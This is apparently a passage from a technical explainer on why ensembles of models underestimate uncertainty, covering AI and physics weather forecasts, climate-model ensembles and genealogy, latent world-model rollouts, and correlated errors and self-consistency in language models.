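Record-breaking weather is a less artificial test. Also in 2025, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared GraphCast and two other AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model in *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*. The physics-based model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, although the AI models did better on many standard benchmarks. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin. A physics-based model can do better on records because its equations still apply in conditions that nobody has recorded. All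 three AI models were deterministic, so the comparison doesn't show whether GenCast or FGN would have given the records a reasonable probability.

More tests of this kind would help, but they are hard to arrange. Mahesh and colleagues point out that such events are rare by definition, and that training uses up most of the years with good observations. They suggest using detailed physics-based simulations, either as extra test cases or as training data, which would leave all the real observations for testing.

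The data can also be wrong. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts over Africa*, note that most AI weather models learn from ERA5, which has known errors in African rainfall because the continent has too few observations. They compared GraphCast, GenCast, FGN and ECMWF's ensemble with three sets of rainfall estimates based on satellites and rain gauges. After they corrected each model's probabilities using past rainfall, the AI models scored a median of about 5 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble, though the ensemble did better in dry, high places.

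After this correction, GraphCast, which makes a single forecast, did about as well overall as FGN with its four networks, although FGN was clearly better at longer lead times. Much of the difference in their original scores must therefore have come from calibration. Forecasters can correct calibration where they have enough past observations, but they have none for a storm stronger than any on record.

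## Climate projections: large ensembles of one model and sets of many models

A weather service can compare the spread of its forecasts with the real weather within days. Climate scientists would have to wait decades to do this for a projection for 2090, so they depend more on comparisons between models. They now have large numbers of runs from several models, enough to estimate how much of the total uncertainty one model's runs capture.

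### One model run many times

A climate model simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice together, often from the past century to 2100, using a greenhouse gas path that scientists choose in advance. In a single-model initial-condition large ensemble, scientists run one such model tens of times with the same greenhouse gases and slightly different starting states. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) notes that the atmosphere typically loses information about its starting state within a few years. After that, each run is a separate sample of what could happen in that model's climate.

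The differences between the runs measure internal variability, the fluctuations that would occur even if greenhouse gases stayed constant. Averaging the runs removes most of these fluctuations and leaves the forced response, the change caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Suppose a region's ten-year average temperature fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. In a single run, these fluctuations could easily hide a warming of 0.3 °C, but the average of 100 runs gives the model's response with a standard error of 0.03 °C.

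The fluctuations can be large even over 30 years. In *The need to account for model error in prediction, projection and attribution*, Doug Smith of the Met Office shows two runs of one model with opposite trends in the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) from 2016 to 2045. The NAO is a see-saw in air pressure between Iceland and the latitudes of Portugal, and it strongly affects how mild and wet European winters are. Someone with only one of those runs might have mistaken a chance trend for an effect of global warming.

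A large ensemble from one model does not show whether the model's response is right. *More accurate quantification of model-to-model agreement in externally forced climatic responses* (Maher, Power and Marotzke, 2021) compared ensembles of 20 to 100 runs and found that the larger ensembles made estimates of internal variability more precise, but not larger.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Lehner and colleagues used large ensembles from seven models, with 16 to 100 runs each, all following the same high-emissions path. They split the variance of a projection, usually for a ten-year average, into three parts:

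- Model uncertainty is the variance of the seven ensemble averages.
- Internal variability is the variance among the runs of one model, averaged over the seven models.
- Scenario uncertainty is the variance between projections for different emissions paths. Few of the seven models had run more than one path, so the researchers took this part from CMIP5, the fifth phase of a project in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments.

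The first two parts are the between-model and within-model terms of the law of total variance. Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about what people will emit. Climate scientists assign no probabilities to the emissions paths, so the size of this part depends on which paths they include.

Internal variability is at first the largest source of uncertainty in projections of global temperature. Model uncertainty then grows and becomes the largest, until scenario uncertainty overtakes it around the middle of the century. The next table gives each source's share of the uncertainty for local temperature, averaged over the globe, from 21 models in CMIP6, the project's sixth phase. The internal share is what remains after subtracting the other two.

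| Ten-year period | Internal variability | Model uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

These shares depend on the set of models as well as on the climate. With the 28 models from CMIP5, model uncertainty made up only 26 percent of the total for 2045–2054 and scenario uncertainty 65 percent. The CMIP6 models differ more in how strongly they warm. The CMIP5 emissions paths also separate in 2006 instead of 2015, so they have longer to diverge.

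Rainfall is noisier. In the seven large ensembles, model uncertainty accounted for a global average of 9 percent of the total uncertainty in local rainfall in the first decade and 34 percent in the fourth. Near Seattle, internal variability still accounts for more than 70 percent of the uncertainty in winter rainfall and snow at the end of the century.

A set of many models with only one run each has the opposite weakness, because an analyst can't easily tell a model's response from its chance fluctuations. The usual method fits a smooth curve to each run and treats the curve as the response. Lehner and colleagues tested this method by treating the runs of a single model as if they came from different models, so any model uncertainty in the results was false. At its peak, this false uncertainty made up between 10 and 50 percent of total uncertainty for temperature over the British Isles,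 depending on the model, and about 10 percent for global temperature.

The table's figures come from this curve-fitting method, so they probably overstate the model share somewhat. For local rainfall in the fourth decade, the method gave a model share of 59 percent with the CMIP models, compared with 34 percent from the large ensembles.

### What one ensemble leaves out

Suppose an engineer who knows the emissions path uses a large ensemble from one model to estimate a temperature range for 2045–2054. If the shares in the table apply, internal variability accounts for 9 parts of the variance and model uncertainty for 65. The ensemble's spread includes only the 9 parts, and its average is off by a typical difference between models. If the real climate behaves like one more model from the same set, and all the distributions are normal, the engineer's 90 percent range will contain the real temperature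 about 32 percent of the time. With the CMIP5 shares, the figure is 47 percent.

The same engineer would do much better with winter rainfall near Seattle. One ensemble covers more than 70 percent of the variance there, and so at least 84 percent of the standard deviation, if the model gets the size of the natural fluctuations right. That assumption is not safe for summer rainfall in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where estimates of the internal share in the first half of the century ranged from about 40 to 80 percent depending on the model.

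Maher and colleagues used six large ensembles to compare the second half of the 20th century with the second half of the 21st. For average temperature, differences between models exceeded internal variability almost everywhere except along Australia's east coast, where the two were similar. The direction of change was mostly the same across models, but its size varied widely. For changes in how much temperature and rainfall vary from year to year, however, internal variability was the larger source of uncertainty outside the tropics and the polar regions.

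Models can even disagree about the direction of a change. Doug Smith compares how the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) responded to changes in sunlight and volcanic eruptions in 50 runs of a Canadian model and 10 runs of a French one. The two ensemble averages moved in opposite directions, and both results were significant at the 1 percent level. A researcher with either ensemble alone would have had a clear answer, but at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The significance test only rules out chance fluctuations within one model.

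### Models with common ancestors

Comparing models does not reliably reveal the uncertainty missing from a single model's ensemble, because modelling groups often copy an existing model and develop it under a new name. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in the last three phases of CMIP. It focused on the code for the atmosphere and found 12 main families.

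According to a summary of the study by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, the three largest families supplied about 70 percent of the models in CMIP6, up from 52 percent in CMIP5. All six CMIP6 models descended from one British atmosphere model had similar cloud behaviour, and as a group they warmed more than average. But warming varied widely within the two largest families, which had 17 and 14 models. Each modelling team adjusts the numbers in its formulas separately, so models with a common ancestor can still give different results.

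Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, measured similarity from the models' errors instead of their code. For 24 models from CMIP3, an earlier phase, they mapped the errors in 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud and wind, against observations from 1979 to 1999. They then calculated how strongly the error maps of different models were correlated. One of their two methods gives an effective number of models equal to

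M² / (sum of all squared correlations)

where M is the number of models and the sum includes each model's correlation of 1 with itself. Unrelated errors give M, and identical errors give 1.

After they removed the error pattern common to all the models, the 24 models counted as 7.5 by this method and 9 by the other. With the common pattern left in, the first method gave only three to four. This count runs higher than the effective number from the earlier section on rollouts would, because it squares the correlations. If every pair of models had the same correlation, a count of 3.5 would mean a correlation of about 0.5, and averaging the 24 models would reduce error only as much as averaging two independent ones.

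Which count matters depends on the use. The models' common error is part of the average model's error, so removing it makes the set look more diverse than it is. But projections usually report the change from each model's own past climate, which cancels any error that stays constant. Pennell and Reichler also acknowledge that errors in simulating the present climate may be a poor guide to errors in future trends. The low count is therefore a reason to distrust the spread of projections, but can't be used to correct it.

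Shared code explains only part of the similarity between models. Nine pairs of models stood out as closely related, and in each pair the two models came from the same centre or shared code. Yet removing one model from each of six of those pairs raised the effective number by less than 10 percent. Modelling groups that share no code still use similar grids and approximations for clouds and other small-scale processes. The error maps of two runs of the same model had a correlation of about 0.93, higher than for any two different models. At that correlation, 100 runs of one model would count as 1.2 models.

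### Weighting and selecting models

If a model appears in a set under several names, a simple average counts it several times. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, had 218 CMIP6 simulations from 37 named models, some of them closely related. They grouped the models into families by comparing long-term maps of temperature and air pressure, checked the groups against what was known of the models' origins, and counted each family once.

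This lowered the median climate sensitivity, the long-run warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, by 0.43 °C and brought it closer to the CMIP5 value. Kuma and colleagues instead weighted models by their ancestry, dividing each ancestor's weight among its descendants. This lowered the average sensitivity of the CMIP6 models by about 0.25 °C but barely changed the CMIP5 average. The two methods define model families differently, but both suggest that part of the increase in sensitivity from CMIP5 to CMIP6 came from counting similar models repeatedly.

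Researchers also weight models by how well they match observations. Lehner and colleagues used the warming trend from 1981 to 2014 and gave each model a weight of

1 / (observed trend + size of the model's error in the trend)

A model that warmed twice as fast as the real world gets half the weight of one that matched the observed rate. In CMIP6, recent warming had a correlation of 0.79 with warming from 1981 to 2100, so the recent trend helps somewhat to predict future warming. The weights reduced model uncertainty, more in CMIP6 than in CMIP5.

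All these methods can go wrong. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) point out in a draft of their study that two models may give similar results because both are close to the truth, and reducing their weight then discards good evidence. Groups may also copy a model because it is good. To reduce the risk of penalising accurate models for being similar, Merrifield and colleagues judge similarity and performance on different quantities. Weighting by past performance can favour a model whose errors happen to cancel, and it can narrow the spread by discarding models that are unusual but plausible.

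Selecting a few models involves the same choices. Merrifield and colleagues' program picks sets of three to five for studies that can't use them all. The best set depends on how much weight the user gives to independence, past performance and a wide range of outcomes.

### When the spread is too wide

One model's spread has been too narrow in the cases so far, but in some seasonal and longer forecasts it appears to be too wide, because the model underestimates how predictable the real climate is. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, define it as a case where the average of a model's runs correlates better with the real climate than with the model's own individual runs. If the real climate behaved like another run of the model, the two correlations would be equal.

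*North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply* (Smith, Scaife and colleagues, 2020) tested predictions of the past six decades. In Doug Smith's account of the results, the average of the runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the observed NAO over the second to ninth years of the forecasts. With that correlation, the average should have varied 79 percent as much as a single run, but it varied only about 7 percent as much. The ratio of predictable components, the usual measure of the paradox, was therefore 11 instead of 1.

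Suppose the real and simulated NAO each have a total standard deviation of 1. The runs then spread around their average with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, as if nothing were predictable. If a forecaster scales the average up to its proper size, the typical error is √(1 − 0.79²), or 0.61. The spread therefore overstates the remaining uncertainty by more than 60 percent.

The spread-error ratio from the previous section would barely reveal this. Before scaling, the ensemble average hardly moves from its long-term value, so its typical error is 0.94 and the ratio is 1.06. The spread is nearly right for the unscaled forecasts, even though some of the information in the ensemble is missing from them.

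Running the model more times helps in this case. With these figures, the average of 10 runs would have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the observed NAO, and the average of 100 runs would have a correlation of just under 0.5. Smith and colleagues estimate that current models need 100 times as many runs as a perfect model to extract the signal. But past observations are still needed to work out how much to scale up the signal. Smith and colleagues scaled the average forecast to match the observed predictable variation, then kept only the runs whose NAO was close to the scaled forecast. This greatly improved predictions of winter climate in Europe and eastern North America.

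### Explanations for the paradox

Most of the physical explanations involve a response that is too weak in the models. Tropical events such as El Niño affect weather over the Atlantic, and Weisheimer and colleagues cite several studies in which the models made this influence too weak. The problem persisted even when researchers gave the models the observed sea temperatures, so errors in predicting the ocean can't be the whole cause. Another possible cause is the feedback from passing storms, which helps keep large weather patterns in place and is too weak over the North Atlantic in almost all current models. Poor simulation of how the ocean and atmosphere affect each other may also contribute.

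A different explanation is that the noise is too strong. The real atmosphere tends to settle into a few persistent patterns, while simulated patterns are less distinct and break up too easily. Finer grids might help with several of these problems. In one set of decadal predictions, a finer grid substantially improved accuracy and the balance of signal and noise, though it isn't clear which part of the simulation accounts for the improvement.

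The paradox may also be partly a chance result of short records. Weisheimer and colleagues report that a few extreme winters account for most of the effect in seasonal NAO forecasts, and that it is absent in the mid-twentieth century. The decadal result uses eight-year averages, and six decades contain only seven that don't overlap, so the ratio of 11 could be far from the true value.

Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, tested forecasts a few weeks ahead. For winter forecasts from 2001 to 2020, with 100 runs each, the ratio for the NAO averaged over days 16 to 45 was about 1.5, which they considered too high to be only a sampling effect. They then used a coarser-grid version of the model with 10 runs per forecast, but with 3,120 start dates from 1959 to 2023 instead of 80. The ratio for the daily NAO was about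 1 at all lead times beyond the first weeks. If coarse grids were the main cause at this range, the coarser version should have done worse. The result makes the paradox look doubtful for forecasts of a few weeks, but it doesn't test decadal forecasts.

The cause of the paradox remains unsettled. Yashas, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked in the title of a June paper why it exists in seasonal prediction. Clement, Cane and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal-to-Noise Problem in Model Simulation of Decadal Climate Modes*, describe growing evidence that outside influences affect regional climate patterns long regarded as natural fluctuations. If every model underestimates such an influence, the split into three sources will count the missing response as internal variability, and scientists will treat something they could learn to predict as chance.

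When models respond too weakly, the spread of their simulated long-term trends can also be too narrow. Doug Smith cites research on North Atlantic winds in which the observed trend from 1951 to 2020 lay outside the range of all 303 simulations. The simulated trends had a similar pattern to the observed one but were much weaker.

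## When all the models share the mistake

An ensemble of models can also give an agent false certainty, because its members share any error that comes from their common data or design. When the models all make the same wrong prediction, an agent that measures its epistemic uncertainty by their disagreement will be as confident as if the prediction were right.

### Two reasons for low disagreement

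Suppose the delivery robot has five networks that agree closely on how long the corridor route takes. The logs contain thousands of corridor trips, so any network that predicted a different time would fit the data badly. But the networks may agree just as closely about a situation the logs don't cover if they all make the same assumption about it.

Such assumptions can come from the training data. If the logs contain no trip across wax, resampling them can't add one. They can also come from missing inputs, because networks that have no input for a condition, such as whether the road is wet, all average over it in the same way. Networks of the same design also tend to extend a pattern beyond the data in similar ways, like the straight-line models that would all rate full speed highest.

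In latent world models, the networks often also share an encoder. Suppose the robot's encoder maps a closed glass door and an open doorway to the same latent state because their camera images differ only in a faint reflection. If 2 percent of the doorways in the logs had a closed glass door, all five networks will learn to predict a 2 percent chance of being stopped, whichever is ahead. In front of a glass door, all five are badly wrong, and their disagreement is close to zero.

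The algebra behind the error floor, with τ for the typical error of one model and ρ for the correlation between two models' errors, shows how misleading this can be. The common part of the errors moves all the predictions together, so it adds nothing to the differences between them. The variance among the M predictions is on average

τ²(1 − ρ)

while the expected squared error of their average is still the floor, τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

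The table compares two sets of five models that predict a stopping distance.

| Why the models agree | Typical error of one model, τ | Correlation of errors, ρ | Disagreement | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data settle the matter | 0.63 m | 0 | 0.63 m | 0.28 m |
| The models share an assumption | 2 m | 0.9 | 0.63 m | 1.92 m |

The models disagree by the same amount in both rows, but the actual error is nearly seven times larger when they share an assumption. A planner can't determine from the predictions alone which case applies.

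### Latent rollouts that return to familiar states

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement signals errors in the recurrent state-space model, the type of latent world model used in earlier Dreamer agents. They trained agents from camera images on four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds per task and a million steps per run. One task was swinging up a pole on a cart, and the other three were making different legged robots run or hop. They tested two versions of the model, one with continuous latent variables and one with categorical variables like those in later Dreamer agents.

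To measure disagreement, the researchers trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The world model generated the rollouts, and the researchers measured at each step how much the five predictions differed. All five networks learned from the latent states of one world model, so they shared its encoder.

The researchers collected 50-step rollouts from each trained agent, starting at 1,000 random states. They used disagreement to select ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states, and ran ten new rollouts from each. To find the true error, they added a decoder that turns a latent state into the positions of the robot's body parts. They then replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator and compared the positions.

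When the model ran without new camera images, its error grew over the 50 steps from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. But disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and soon fell to the same low level. When the model received a real image at every step and predicted only one step ahead, it remained accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

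This probably happens because the rollouts drift back to latent states that the training data covered well. For example, a rollout might start with a robot lying on its back and show it running normally a few steps later, while the robot in the simulator is still on its back. The five networks learned from plenty of normal running, so they agree about what comes next. Berger and colleagues call this attractor behaviour. They looked for it by projecting the latent states onto two dimensions and drawing arrows for the model's steps from one state to the next. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main streams of arrows.

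Berger and colleagues saw different behavior in a model ensemble that predicts physical states directly, which they took from Infoprop and tested on a similar running robot. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, and disagreement among its models rose along with the error. Its predictions were no better, but a planner could have used the disagreement to detect that they were unreliable.

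The researchers also compared the rewards predicted in the latent rollouts with what the same actions earned in the simulator, using all 1,000 rollouts from each training run. The predictions were systematically too high, except when the model received real images. A trained agent spends much of its time performing well, so the familiar states are probably also high-reward states. An agent that learns from such rollouts gets credit for rewards it wouldn't earn in the real environment.

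Berger and colleagues call the evidence for the attractor qualitative and treat it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. It rests on two-dimensional pictures of selected rollouts, and they have no formal account of the mechanism. They also tested only one family of latent models, and compared it with one ensemble of physical-state models on one task. The finding that disagreement doesn't follow the error is firmer, because it comes from averages over 500 rollouts for each kind of start.

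Some of the measured error may come from the replay. The agent chose its actions in response to imagined states, so it couldn't correct its balance in the simulator. A small early difference can make a hopping robot fall, even if the model is fairly good. But the replay doesn't explain why disagreement decreased.

It was also hard for disagreement to grow because Berger and colleagues measured it over only one step at a time, as in Singh's study of a four-legged robot. Five separate world models, each with its own encoder and its own rollouts, might give a better warning, but the team didn't test that. They suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve it.

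### Many answers from one language model

Shared errors are easier to measure in language models, because researchers can give many models the same questions with known answers. Developers often ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. They also treat the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. Like rollouts from one world model, these answers share their model's errors.

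Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 percent. A majority vote of five answers is then right 32 percent of the time, and a vote of 51 is right only about 7 percent of the time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more.

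Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the answers varies, detected Llama 8B's varying errors on science questions with an AUC of 0.88, but its consistent errors with an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This drop follows almost by definition, since a consistent error is one where the answers don't vary. A detector that reads the model's internal state doesn't rely on resampling, so its drop in AUC from 0.91 to 0.73 is more informative.

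For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77 percent of cases on this test, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, and its samples agreed less often.

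Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the smaller model's accuracy dropped from 50 to 29 percent, though the intervals overlap. Some of the questions may also have wrong answer keys. Agreement was still positively correlated with being right in every comparison. Ding calculated that stopping once the answers agreed would use 60 percent fewer samples without increasing errors.

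Models that reason in writing before they answer make fewer errors, but their wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. But the share of problems that the models got wrong in most samples fell from 37 to 14 percent. On one set of mathematics problems, a vote of eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reason and for models that don't, so resampling does help where a model's errors vary.

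### Different language models, same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models choose the same wrong option. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

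Shared mistakes make agreement between models weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4 percent of questions and would pick the same wrong option in a third of those. When they agreed, they would be wrong about 2 percent of the time. If instead both are wrong on 10 percent of questions and pick the same wrong option in 60 percent of those, their agreed answers are wrong about 8 percent of the time. That is still better than one model alone, but about four times the error rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

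Some wrong options are so tempting that nearly every model picks them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this when comparing 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. In most groups of pairs, wrong answers still matched more often than estimated. This test is strict, perhaps too strict for judging risk, because it discounts errors that tempt every model, which are the most dangerous kind.

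They then looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. Differences in meaning between two models' answers to open-ended prompts did not help. They got better predictions by compressing the two models' texts together and measuring how much the texts shrank, which indicates how many patterns they share. The excess of matching errors was about half as large in the pairs with the least similar patterns as in those with the most similar. But the relationship was weak overall, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after they accounted for accuracy and meaning.

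Models from different developers don't reliably make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. But some models' errors do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored ten models on 62 questions and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, while the other eight models had an average correlation of 0.90.

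Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and no group beat the best single model. However, groups of different models did better than several programs from one model.

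Giving models retrieved documents doesn't eliminate shared mistakes either. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all three models in a group gave the same wrong answer to about 6 percent of medical questions, with or without access to documents.

Multiple-choice tests may understate how often all the models fail together, because with enough models one is likely to guess right. Among 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions, every model failed on 10 of them. A world model has no list of options to choose from, so the open-ended result is probably the better comparison. Chen also found that when models were about equally accurate, combining answers from three of them beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7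 percentage points.

### Errors that a second model can catch

If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is strong evidence of a problem, even though agreement is only weak evidence that the models are right. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues tested whether comparing models catches errors that resampling one model misses in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). They took five models of similar size and compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. Among the 5 percent of cases where a model's own answers varied least, its wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than its right ones did.

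Hamidieh and colleagues added disagreement between models to the variation within one model, which improved average error detection on all ten of their main tasks. On a set of short factual questions, the AUC for detecting GPT-4o's errors rose from 0.59 to 0.70, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.53 to 0.58. The method worked best on questions with one right answer and less well on summaries, since two models can write different but equally good summaries. The researchers warn that it can underestimate uncertainty if all the models learned from similar data.

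In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) feed the first model's answer to a second model and calculate how improbable each word is under the second model. The second model doesn't generate an answer of its own. The table gives the average AUC for detecting the first model's errors in pairs where the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points.

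| Signal | Multiple-choice exam questions | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without a source text | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Improbability to the second model | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Whether the second model's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The second model's own answer did clearly better than resampling on exam questions and mathematics, and about as well on trivia. Part of its advantage must come from greater accuracy rather than from different errors. But in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, detection improved even when the second model was less than half the size of the first.

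The second model doesn't help detect errors that both models make. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the improbability signal had an AUC of 0.42, while the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps the two models share.

The measured share of errors that a second model can catch depends on which errors a study counts. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen 14B made a consistent error. Kim and colleagues' figure of 60 percent is much higher, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and their models had to choose from a few options. In Tan and colleagues' test, also reading a second model's internal state raised the AUC for detecting Llama 8B's consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83.

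### Checks against outside evidence

Comparing rollouts with real trajectories can reveal an error that every model shares. Developers set aside some recorded trajectories before training. After training, they start the model from a recorded state, give it the recorded actions and compare its rollouts with the real trajectory at several horizons. If the real outcome falls outside the range of the rollouts too often, the rollouts are unreliable, even if the models agree closely.

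Recorded trips may not include the actions a planner would choose, so it also helps to carry out some planned actions and compare the results, as Berger and colleagues did in a simulator.

Held-out trips also tend to resemble the training trips. If six months of records cover only dry floors, a random tenth of them will include no waxed floors. Holding back a whole building or season is a harder test. Researchers did something similar with a weather model when they removed all strong cyclones from its training data. Even this tests only the kinds of novelty that the records contain.

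Developers need many trips to show that a failure is rare. If n trips contain no failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the collision risk is no higher than 0.135 percent, the figure from the robot's original stopping model, they would need about 2,200 stops without a collision.

A model built on different principles can reveal errors that come from the logs or from how neural networks learn. Under steady braking, stopping distance is inversely proportional to grip, so losing a third of the grip turns an 8 m stop into a 12 m stop. A physics model that allowed for a range of grip would have covered the wet road even if no log did, and its predictions would have differed from those of all five networks.

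Comparing a neural network with a physics model would not reveal a mistaken assumption built into both, such as level ground. Models developed separately can still share errors, as climate scientists found with models that share no code but use similar approximations. When two models disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and a crude physics model may disagree with a good network most of the time.

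In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues write that the value of testing a policy in a world model depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. They also warn that shared representations and data can make several parts of a system fail together. Kim and colleagues show this effect in language models that grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. A policy trained and tested in the same world model can get an inflated score for the same reason.

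Checking calibration against real outcomes can reveal a bias that all the models share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Not all of this correlation reflects shared mistakes, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who give every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, though neither has made a mistake.

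The shared bias is better evidence. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by averages of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points. A forecaster could detect this bias by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes, but not by comparing the models with one another, and could then correct later forecasts on similar questions.

Such a correction fixes only the average. Developers can also check groups of cases separately, such as wet and dry roads, but only if somebody recorded which group each case belonged to.

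## Planning with the missing uncertainty

Suppose the delivery robot may enter a street only if the risk of needing more than 11 m to stop is below 1 percent. The single world model predicts a risk of 0.135 percent, so a planner that uses it approves the street. The five models that fit the data equally well predict an average risk of 9.2 percent, so a planner that uses all five rejects it, and more rollouts would not change either decision.

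A rejection helps only if the robot has something better to do, and what that is depends on where the 9.2 percent comes from.

### Different responses to randomness and ignorance

If the risk comes purely from randomness, grip varies unpredictably from one stop to the next, and every model gives a 9.2 percent risk of collision. Practice stops would not make the next stop more predictable, but the robot can leave itself more room, or its owner can buy insurance. An insurer can set a price because, if 1,000 such robots each brake once, about 92 will collide, give or take 9.

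The five models have the same average but give different collision risks. One gives 42 percent, another gives 3.6 percent, and the other three give close to zero. If the 1,000 robots drive on the same kind of road, about 420 of them will collide, or about 36, or hardly any, depending on which model is right. Adding more robots doesn't reduce this uncertainty about the collision rate.

However, the robot can find out which model is right. It could make a practice stop on an empty stretch of the same road. If it stops in 8 m, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the models that predicted this well, and the average risk falls from 9.2 to 1.3 percent. A second stop in 8 m lowers it to 0.6 percent, and the planner can approve the street. (A long practice stop would raise the estimate instead.)

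Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of world-model safety. Epistemic uncertainty can be a reason to gather information or restrict what the robot does, while aleatoric uncertainty can require robust control even after more data arrive. Some responses, such as slowing down, work for both. If stopping distances grow with the square of speed, driving about 6 percent slower lowers the five models' average risk to 1 percent.

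### Penalties for uncertain steps

An agent that learns only from recordings can't make practice stops, so it has to stay close to what the recordings cover. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward that the model predicts:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

MOReL uses a threshold instead. If a rollout enters a region where the models disagree too much, it ends there with a very low reward.

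λ must be large enough to keep the planner from choosing bad routes, but small enough that it can still choose good unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, the robot knew a 60-second route, but the best of 100 unfamiliar routes that really took 65 seconds appeared to take about 55. Suppose the planner adds λ times the model's typical error of 4 seconds to the predicted time of each unfamiliar route. With λ = 1.25, it still chooses a bad route 46 percent of the time. With λ = 2.5, it does so less than 1 percent of the time, but the 10-second penalty means that an unfamiliar route that really took 50 seconds would typically look no better than the known one.

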